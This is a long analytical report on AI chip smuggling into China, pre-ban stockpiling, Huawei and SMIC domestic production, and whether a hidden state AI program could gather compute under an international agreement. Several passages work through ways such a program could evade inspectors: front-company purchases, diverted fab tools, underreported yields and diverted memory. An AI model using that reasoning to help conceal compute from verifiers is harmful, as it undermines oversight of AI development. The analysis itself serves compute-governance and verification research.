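Most of the gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI comes from 2025. Epoch AI counts about 30% more chips that year and estimates that each had about 19% more computing power, because it thinks roughly half were B200s or the newer B300s. The evidence favours Epoch AI here, since the Supermicro indictment, the missing Megaspeed chips and the Financial Times's reporting on dealers all involve Nvidia's Blackwell generation. For 2024, the main disagreement is over what share of smuggled chips were old A100s. CNAS assumed about a third and Epoch AI about a sixth.

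Each of the three medians lies well inside the other two estimates' intervals. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI used the CNAS dealer ranges.

Trade statistics are a more independent check because they do not require a guess about how much smuggling is detected. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, also for Epoch AI) compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $35,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 91,000 chips, or a fifth of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's two-year model. However, countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through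 a third port, and not every server contains accelerators.

Searches for named chips find far less smuggling. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that C4ADS, the non-profit that studied Chinese procurement contracts, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. That is fewer than 400 chips at the same price. Such a search would miss accelerators labeled as ordinary computer equipment.

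American officials believe that China has smuggled more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. The officials have not published how they reached this figure. Because it is a minimum, it is compatible with all three models.

### How large a share this is

By Epoch AI's estimate, 660,000 smuggled H100e made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's, about as much as the American company xAI had at the time. ChinaTalk's inventory gives a similar Chinese share. It lists about 460,000 H100e of legal imports and 904,000 of domestically made chips, so adding 660,000 smuggled H100e makes about 2 million, 33% of them smuggled. ChinaTalk's own estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e lowers the share to 25%, or to 16% if the total also includes the million or so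 H100e that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese firms rent abroad. At the top of Epoch AI's interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of the hardware inside China. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have since failed.

Nvidia gives a much lower figure. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that diversion amounted to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". That figure excludes smuggling that has not reached a court. Even a full count would be small relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales, but China started with so few AI chips that the smuggled ones make a large difference there.

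### What happened in 2026

Epoch AI's count stops in December 2025, and the figures for 2026 are much rougher. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumes that China will smuggle 276,000 chips in 2026, 4% of what American designers planned to produce, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). That is almost the same as Epoch AI's count for 2025, which implies that smuggling continues at the same pace.

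The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chip production. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, but does not explain how it converts the number of chips into power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides that figure by the power rating of each chip and gets 1.5 million B200s or about 2.1 million H200s. Either number would be well above Epoch AI's upper limit.

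The gap shrinks if the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, including processors, fans and network cards. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H200s. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, the total by mid-November 2026 would be nearly 1.1 million H100e. SemiAnalysis's estimate could be close to Epoch AI's trend or more than three times as high, depending on what the 1.5 gigawatts covers and which chips it includes.

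Smuggling may well have stayed high in 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had legally entered mainland China by November, so licensed sales did little to satisfy demand. Expansión cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled in recent months, which could mean that demand had grown or the arrests had cut supply.

Extrapolating beyond November is riskier still, because the new American rule requires licences for the main transit countries. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says he expects smugglers to move to other countries.

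### Why one program could not collect the total

The national total of smuggled chips is a poor guide to the largest cluster that anyone could build from them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the decisive question is whether China can centralise enough computing power, which can't be judged from a count of all its accelerators. Smuggled chips arrived over at least two years, in several generations, and went to startups, universities and cloud companies. A New York Times investigation traced nearly 400 servers through serial numbers in Chinese filings, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. At eight chips each, that is about 3,200 chips, spread across three companies in different parts of the country.

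Some buyers have probably obtained many more chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba obtained the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case, which contain about 16,000 chips. No court has tested that claim. If it is right, a rich company with a cooperative supplier can assemble a large cluster from smuggled hardware alone. But Alibaba already runs data centres and has an obvious commercial use for the chips, so a large delivery to it would not reveal a secret project.

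A government could order the owners of the scattered chips to hand them over, but it would get a mixed collection of machines and alert hundreds of firms and their engineers, which a hidden program could not risk. Buying secretly through its own front companies would avoid this. Such purchases could be among the 18% of smuggled chips that Epoch AI's model assumes bypass dealers and brokers, or about 126,000 of the 700,000 H100e in its Chinese-end estimate. Epoch AI chose that share by judgement, because every diversion case it knows of went through middlemen.

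## How far does a stockpile bought in advance go?

A buyer who acts before a ban can order identical machines in bulk at the ordinary price, without smugglers or the risk of seizure in transit. In April 2026, Epoch AI put grey-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the builder's price, and they have risen since. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000, or over $110,000 per chip) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to a source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

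Buying early also has a cost, because next year's chips are better value. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in computing power per dollar at about 30% a year. Someone who stocks up t years before a ban therefore gets 1/1.3^t as much computing power per dollar as someone who buys on the last lawful day. A buyer who misses that day pays the grey-market markup instead. Leaving aside interest and storage, buying early is as expensive as buying smuggled chips if the stockpile is bought about a year and a half before the ban and the markup is 1.5 times the normal price, or a little over two and a half years before and the markup is 2 times. At either markup, a stockpile bought a year before the ban is cheaper than smuggled chips, even if it goes unused until then.

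### Purchases ahead of the American rules

The best-known Chinese stockpile was partly an accident. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded the AI company DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other Chinese companies had as many, all of them large technology firms. *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia institute NSDPI, dates the purchase to 2020, two years before the controls. High-Flyer wanted the chips for trading research, and nothing in either account suggests that it foresaw a ban. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, 10,000 A100s equal about 3,200 H100e.

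The October 2022 rule then gave Chinese buyers a second chance to stockpile, because Nvidia could still sell them the H800 and the A800, a similarly slowed version of the A100. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood by December 2022 that these sales defeated the purpose of the rule, but it did not stop them until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI. High-Flyer bought H800s during this period, and SemiAnalysis later estimated its holding at 10,000 or more.

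The H20 rush was the most deliberate of the three. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a ban in 2024, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, which carries reporting by Nikkei Asia. In the first three months of 2025, they and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, as Liu reported at the time in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. That was about 1.3 million chips. The US imposed a licence requirement in April, before Nvidia had filled most of the orders.

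Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, between the chip's launch in 2024 and the ban. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) put 2024 shipments at about a million chips worth $12 billion, which leaves roughly $6 billion for early 2025. Even if all the early-2025 chips were part of the rush, buyers received less than 40% of the $16 billion they had ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* reports that the three big firms accumulated around a million H20s, but a source in the KrASIA article says deliveries fell short.

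Companies probably put many of these H20s to use immediately rather than stockpiling them, because they needed the chips to run DeepSeek's models, which became popular in China in early 2025.

The H20 was also expensive for its computing power. Buyers paid $18 billion for 220,000 H100e, or about $82,000 per H100e, while dealers had charged about $50,000 for a smuggled H100 in 2024. They accepted this because they wanted the H20 for answering requests, which the Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates it does 20% faster than the H100. Buying before a ban is therefore cheap only if the chips still on sale are good at what the buyer needs.

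### What limits the size of a stockpile

Money is the first limit on how many chips most buyers can stockpile. At $35,000 each, the price in the Lui order, a million H100s would cost $35 billion, before any buildings or power supply. A large state or one of the richest technology companies could afford that. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the ban on chips, never money.

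Chip production also limits how fast a buyer can build a stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, which implies average production of roughly 1.1 million H100e a month. A buyer who secured a tenth of that output would need about nine months to collect a million. It would also be bidding against American cloud companies, which have been buying nearly everything Nvidia can supply. A few weeks' warning of a ban would therefore do little to help a buyer that hadn't already placed orders.

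Large orders attract attention. Reporters learned the names of the main H20 buyers and the value of their orders almost at once. IFP then cited the size of the orders as evidence that they were unlawful. American rules already barred H20s from Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, and IFP calculated that the buyers would need about 500 separate data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 chips, to stay below the limit. It urged the government to stop the shipments, and soon after it published, Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement. The timing does not prove that the orders led to the ban, but rushed buying gives officials a reason to act before the chips are delivered.

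A buyer must also foresee the ban, and Chinese firms have often had warning. One executive told Nikkei Asia that the industry had "widely anticipated" the H20 rule, and a leak gave Huawei nearly six months to store HBM before the December 2024 controls. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies tried to secure rented computing abroad because they feared that Washington would restrict it, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026). A bill to allow such limits had passed the House of Representatives in January and was waiting in the Senate.

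A buyer with money, supply and advance warning can still fail to stockpile chips if its own government blocks their import. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal about 600,000 H100e, nearly three times all that China obtained in H20s. CNA reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while Beijing held back the rest.

A government planning a hidden program would face fewer of these obstacles than Alibaba did. It would control its own customs service, and if it were negotiating an AI agreement it meant to break, it would know the likely start date better than any company could. But the other parties would also know the date, and they would have good reason to watch its purchases during the talks.

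### Ageing relative to everyone else

A stored chip doesn't get slower, but a stockpile's share of the world's computing power shrinks as everyone else keeps buying. If a program starts with a share s and the world total grows by a factor g each year, its share after t years is s ÷ g^t.

One million H100e was 5% of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If that total tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the share would fall to 1.7% after one year and 0.6% after two. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the latest yearly growth in computing capacity slightly lower, at 2.6 times, but put growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, at 4.6 times.

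| Growth assumption | Growth per year | Share at purchase | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, 2025 rate | 3 times | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Computing capacity, latest rate | 2.6 times | 5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Capacity to run agents, latest rate | 4.6 times | 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

At the latest rate for computing capacity, the stockpile's share halves about every nine months. The last row is rougher, since it assumes that the million H100e also started with 5% of the capacity to run agents. That capacity grows faster partly because newer chips have much faster memory. Epoch AI finds that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. An old stockpile's share therefore falls faster for running models than for plain arithmetic.

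Future growth could differ from all three rates. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, so 2.5 times a year is a reasonable guess for the stock's growth over the next year or two. The table also assumes that none of the stockpiled chips break.

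A stockpile's share of the world's computing power shrinks because other buyers keep adding newer chips. If an international agreement stopped the production of new accelerators, a hidden stockpile would keep its share, and if the agreement also made other countries give up chips, its share would rise. A hidden program is most likely to exist under such an agreement, so it would largely avoid the decline that a Chinese company's stockpile faces today.

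### Are advanced chips hard to stockpile?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile" because new generations make old ones outdated within years or even months, so a company cut off from new chips soon cannot compete. This matters to his proposal that countries could import advanced chips only if they accepted international oversight of their largest AI projects, since a country that could rely on its stockpile would have less to lose by refusing.

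The turnover shows in the H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 but brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H20 orders also support Belfield, for a reason he did not give. Three of China's richest companies prepared for months and still did not get most of the chips they wanted.

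DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, fourteen months after H800 sales to China ended. CSIS judges the company's models of that period broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million H800-hours, which 10,000 H800s would supply in under twelve days. So a modest stock of chips could still train a model near the frontier more than a year after their last legal sale.

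SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer also had about 30,000 H20s and at least 10,000 H100s. If that is right, DeepSeek kept buying newer chips to add to its old stock whenever it could, much as Belfield would expect.

I think his claim holds for a company in a race but not for a program with a fixed goal. At the utilisation assumed earlier, a million H100s would complete a run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations in about nine days, whether they made up 5% of the world's stock or 0.7%. Better methods would also let the program do more with the same chips. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that improvements in algorithms are worth a threefold increase in computing power each year. If that continued for two years, and the program could learn or invent the improvements, a model that once needed 2.7 × 10^26 operations would need about 3 × 10^25. According to the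 same source, the computing power used for leading models grows 4.6 times a year, so the program would improve but still fall behind open competitors.

### The records a lawful purchase leaves

Chips bought before the controls can also give a barred buyer a cover story for chips acquired later. A company that owned A100s before October 2022 broke no American rule by keeping them, and it could point to that stock if anyone asked about its hardware. Sometimes sales records make that explanation implausible. Bloomberg obtained invoices showing that Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre supplier, sold 308 Supermicro and Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary in May and June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* points out that the makers first shipped those models well after the 2022 ban, so the machines were unlikely to be old stock.

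A hidden program would have the opposite problem, because lawful sales are easy to trace. Outsiders can already reconstruct many of these sales from public figures. Epoch AI attributes about half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue in 2023 to 2025 to five companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) and estimates Chinese purchases from Nvidia's reported revenue. Nvidia and the server builders have much better information, including invoices and delivery addresses. Once an agreement began, inspectors could ask them for a list of past customers and then ask each customer to show its chips.

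Belfield's proposal would formalise this with a registry that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction. He thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A registry works best for chips made after it opens. For older chips, the seller's files identify the first buyer but may miss later sales. IFP wrote in 2025 that the United States had no effective oversight of chips after export. An owner could therefore claim to have resold or scrapped some older chips. Inspectors might accept that claim for a few hundred chips, but they would want proof for 50,000.

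The documented stockpiles are a biased sample because they exclude any that left no trace. Still, High-Flyer was a private fund that bought its A100s when no export rule restricted the purchase, and reporters later established how many it had.

A hidden program would therefore need chips that no seller ever listed under its name. It could have a front company buy them before the ban, when the purchase would break no export rule and carry no grey-market markup. But the front would still be on the seller's list, and after the ban it would have to account for the hardware. Megaspeed is in that position now, and in November 2026 it said it had hired a law firm to count all its processors. Chips from a factory under the program's own government would leave no foreign sales record.

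## Can domestic factories replace imported chips?

A country that makes its own accelerators does not need to smuggle them or buy them from foreign sellers. Among countries that cannot freely import Nvidia's chips, China has come closest to this, mostly through the telecoms company Huawei. ChinaTalk counts 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips, of which two Huawei accelerators, the Ascend 910B and 910C, account for about 700,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head accounts for about 70,000 and the designer Cambricon for 44,000.

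Many of those chips are only partly Chinese. Huawei designed its own, but it got much of the silicon from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea. Analysts expected both supplies to run out in 2026. After that, output depends mainly on what Chinese factories can make.

### From design to finished chip

China has plenty of AI chip designers, and ChinaTalk lists ten companies that have shipped accelerators. Their difficulty is getting the chips manufactured.

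A factory, or fab, prints the design onto a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across and cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which Chinese fabs cannot buy. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses an older type of machine and prints the finest layers in several passes. This works, but SemiAnalysis notes that each further improvement adds cost and risk. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's densest process in volume production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

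Estimates of China's capacity at this level differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) projected that SMIC alone would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that puts the whole country's capacity below 20,000, presumably also per month. A second Chinese company, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun making similar chips, but Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026) forecasts only several thousand wafers a month from it by the end of 2026.

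Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, matters as much as the number of wafers. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, D is about 0.26 per square centimetre, and the same fab would get these results from larger dies:

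| Die | Area | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% | about 14 |

The 70% yield is an assumption, since SMIC publishes no yields. The bottom row is close to a case reported by Tom's Hardware, in which about four out of five Cambricon dies from SMIC fail to meet their targets.

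Each Ascend 910C or 950 contains two dies. A wafer would therefore yield about seven 910Cs, totaling 5.5 H100e, or 25 of the newer 950s, totaling about 12.5. Each 950 is weaker than a 910C at 16 bits, but Huawei gets more than twice as much computing power from a wafer of 950s. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

The next component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make it, a manufacturer thins ordinary memory dies, stacks them, and connects them with thousands of vertical wires. One bad layer or joint can ruin the stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack succeeds independently 95.6% of the time, about 70% of stacks work. At 84% per layer, only 25% do. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two people who give roughly these yields for HBM3E, a recent generation. They put the market leader, SK Hynix, at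 around 70% and the Chinese memory maker CXMT at 20% to 30%. In testing, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation.

CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of December 2026. The smaller company XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found no confirmed production there. The article concluded that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

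Packaging joins logic dies and HBM on a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. China is strong in packaging because foreign chip companies for decades outsourced assembly and testing to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Even so, Epoch AI assumes only 80% of finished Ascend packages work. Manufacturers can test dies and stacks beforehand and discard the bad ones, but a failure during packaging wastes good parts, including scarce HBM.

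### The dies from TSMC and the memory from Samsung

Huawei made up for the weakness of its domestic suppliers with two stockpiles. The first came from TSMC, which American rules bar from making advanced chips for Huawei. Epoch AI says that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch calls a shell company. Patel and colleagues put this stockpile at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

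Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain roughly 2 million dies, so the TSMC supply alone could have covered both years, even after packaging losses. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the remaining dies to last at most nine more months, and expected SMIC to be able to replace them by then.

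The HBM stockpile is harder to replace. Huawei had months of warning before Washington announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024, and the rule did not require full compliance until the end of that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers accumulated 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung, which shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the total was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

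Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 45 million gigabytes of this memory left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes in total, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of that, about 166 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each, which used about 122 million gigabytes at an 80% packaging yield.

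Huawei may also have smuggled in some HBM. Analysts suspect two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, because their published revenues jumped. Patel and colleagues say the companies supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, and believe this trade has since stopped. Epoch AI estimates that if the unusual revenue came from HBM sales at $15 a gigabyte, it would represent enough HBM for another 150,000 910Cs, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

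### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). That would be nearly as much computing power as ChinaTalk's count of all Chinese-designed chips up to then. The table uses Epoch AI's units, which count an Ascend 950 as about 0.5 H100e and a 910C as about 0.79.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
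|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Only a seventh of the computing power comes from chips with Chinese HBM. If foreign memory supplies stopped altogether, that year's output would fall to about 500,000 H100e, three-quarters of it in 950PRs. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100e by the same method, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found a similar share, though it more generously assumed 2 million Huawei chips.

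The figure for Chinese HBM looks too high. It assumes that CXMT and XMC supplied HBM for 240,000 950DTs, but by late 2026 CXMT was only about to begin limited HBM3E production and XMC's line was unconfirmed. However, CXMT has sent Huawei samples of the older HBM3, which might fill some of the gap. Removing all 240,000 chips would still leave 760,000 H100e, so the error matters more for later years than for the 2026 total. It also matters a great deal to individual customers. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre, two-thirds of the number Epoch AI thought Chinese HBM could support all year.

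Sources also disagree about the 950PR's memory. Tom's Hardware says the chip carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI infers from a photograph that the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM and is probably more like LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops. Epoch AI's reading fits the other evidence better, because if the chip used HBM, Huawei would need a large supplier that nobody has identified.

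The units of other published figures need checking. TrendForce cites a report that Huawei plans to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and have a total Ascend capacity of 1.6 million "units". Each 910C contains two dies, so 600,000 chips would contain 1.2 million dies. If the 1.6 million "units" are dies, they are enough for only 800,000 two-die chips. The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million Ascends, which Epoch AI cites in support of its own estimate, is for shipments rather than capacity.

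All these totals use peak speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice. Huawei's customers are limited by the supply of chips rather than by price. According to TrendForce, a 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan in 2026, up from 60,000 at the start of the year, and a 910C cost more than 110,000 yuan. The cards alone therefore cost somewhat over $20,000 per H100e, far less than the grey-market price of an H200.

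### Whether memory is the tightest limit

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that SMIC could already make far more Ascend dies than Huawei had memory for. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it could pair every die with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But they expected CXMT to supply only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but not on TSMC or chip-printing machines.

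Other evidence supports the same conclusion. CXMT decided to go ahead at yields as low as 20%, and Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' sources. Huawei is also using slower memory in half of its 2026 chips. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei's use of it is the main reason their forecast of fewer than a million Ascends without more foreign HBM now looks too low.

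The conclusion depends on SMIC's output being as large as Patel and colleagues think. Suppose that Nikkei's lower figure of 20,000 wafers a month is right and that half of them go to Ascends. At the yields in the first table, a year's wafers would make about 3 million 950s but only 840,000 910Cs. Memory would still limit production of the 950, which has the smaller die, but the 910C would come close to running short of silicon as well.

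Over the next few years, the limit on Huawei's output should shift from HBM supply toward the low density of SMIC's circuits. Using SemiAnalysis's wafer forecasts, Epoch AI expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Chinese HBM alone would then let Huawei produce nearly a million H100e a year, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided, at a cost of over $40 billion, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

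### Dependence on foreign tools

Chinese fabs run largely on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Patel and colleagues say that ASML's older NXT:1980 lithography machines can make chips of the kind SMIC produces for Huawei, and that export rules still allow them into China and even into some SMIC plants. When Washington adds a control, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, so Chinese companies have time to order years' worth of equipment, as CXMT did in 2024. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

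The controls also cover some manufacturing steps more fully than others. Epoch AI finds that they cover the tools that fill the vertical wires in stacked memory with metal, and the American machines that etch the holes for those wires, but not equivalent etching machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Most machines for bonding one die to another are unrestricted. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, drew 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

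A fab also needs replacement parts and engineers who can keep the machines within tolerance. The October 2022 rule requires Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, including servicing the machines. It does not bind Dutch or Japanese engineers, whose own governments set their rules. Components are even harder to block, because suppliers in countries without matching controls can keep selling them. Patel and colleagues give the example of VAT, a Swiss company whose parts go into the vacuum chambers of chipmaking tools.

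SMIC has kept expanding under these limits, but some foreign parts and service still reach it, so we can't infer from its record how long a fab could run without either. Under an international agreement that also stopped trade in parts, output would probably decline gradually as yields worsened and machines broke down. Chinese toolmakers such as SiCarrier, which Huawei created to copy foreign equipment, would have to supply replacements.

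### Could a secret factory make the chips?

None of the factories described so far is secret. SMIC and CXMT are listed companies, and Huawei announces its chips years ahead. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years.

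A secret domestic factory almost certainly could not make chips at Nvidia's current level. China has open state support, thousands of experienced engineers and billions of dollars of foreign tools a year, yet Epoch AI judges its best accelerator to be about four years behind. Hiding a fab's owner has also not kept the fab itself out of the news. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* cites a Financial Times report on three plants that would make AI chips for Huawei. Their ownership was unclear, and Huawei denied having plans for its own plants, but reporters still learned what the plants were for and when they would open. Such reports cover only the plants that reporters found, so they cannot rule out others that stayed secret.

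But a hidden program could manage with weaker chips, and it would need few wafers. Getting 100,000 H100e would take 200,000 Ascend 950s, so the program would need enough dies for 250,000 to allow for packaging losses. That is 500,000 working dies, or 10,000 wafers at 50 working dies per wafer. Spread over a year, the program would need about 830 wafers a month, which is less than a day of SMIC's capacity if SMIC can process 45,000 a month.

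A secret fab would be complex even at low volume, because a line that makes 830 wafers a month needs nearly every type of machine that a line making 45,000 does. A country without a chip industry would have to buy the whole set from a few foreign suppliers, and that order would be very hard to explain. China could draw the machines from an industry that already imports them in bulk. Patel and colleagues suspect that buyers may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported tools to fabs other than those declared. So Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is much stronger for most countries than for China, at least for chips that are a few years old.

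They also argue that if smaller computing facilities became dangerous enough to make covert fabs worthwhile, the fabs would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres. That may not be true at this scale. By their rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e, a data centre with 100,000 H100e would draw about 100 megawatts, while a pilot line making 830 wafers a month might well use much less. The tools and the specialists who run them would probably reveal the line sooner than its size or electricity use.

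### Unrecorded output from a known factory

A government with a working chip industry would have little reason to take that risk, because it could divert chips from an existing plant. The 830 wafers a month are under 2% of Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's capacity, though outside estimates of that capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output also vary widely, from 200,000 Ascend chips to more than 800,000.

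A plant with poor yields can hide chips by underreporting its yield, even from someone who knows how many wafers it processes. Suppose a line makes 50,000 wafers of Ascend 950 dies a year, about 9% of SMIC's capacity, and 35% of the dies work but the plant reports 30%. The difference would be about 360,000 working dies, enough after packaging losses for some 140,000 chips, or roughly 70,000 H100e. Reuters' sources give a range for CXMT's HBM yield that is ten percentage points wide. If the true yield were 30% and the company reported 20%, a third of its working stacks would be unreported.

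At present, HBM would limit such a scheme more than silicon would. Equipping 250,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about a million stacks, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to receive from Chinese suppliers in all of 2026. A tenth of that supply would be enough for only 12,000 H100e, and Huawei's customers would notice the loss. The 2024 stockpile could supply more. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of it is Huawei's. The other 20%, about 2.6 million stacks, would be enough for 325,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Some of those stacks have surely gone into other Chinese accelerators, but nobody outside China knows how many.

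LPDDR would avoid the problem. CXMT makes it in bulk for phones and computers, so diverting a modest amount would not stand out. By Epoch AI's figures, the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second. Its bandwidth and computing speed are both about half the H100's, so the ratio between them is about the same. Such a chip could be useful for training as well as for the prompt-reading stage Huawei designed it for, if the software and the links between chips were good enough.

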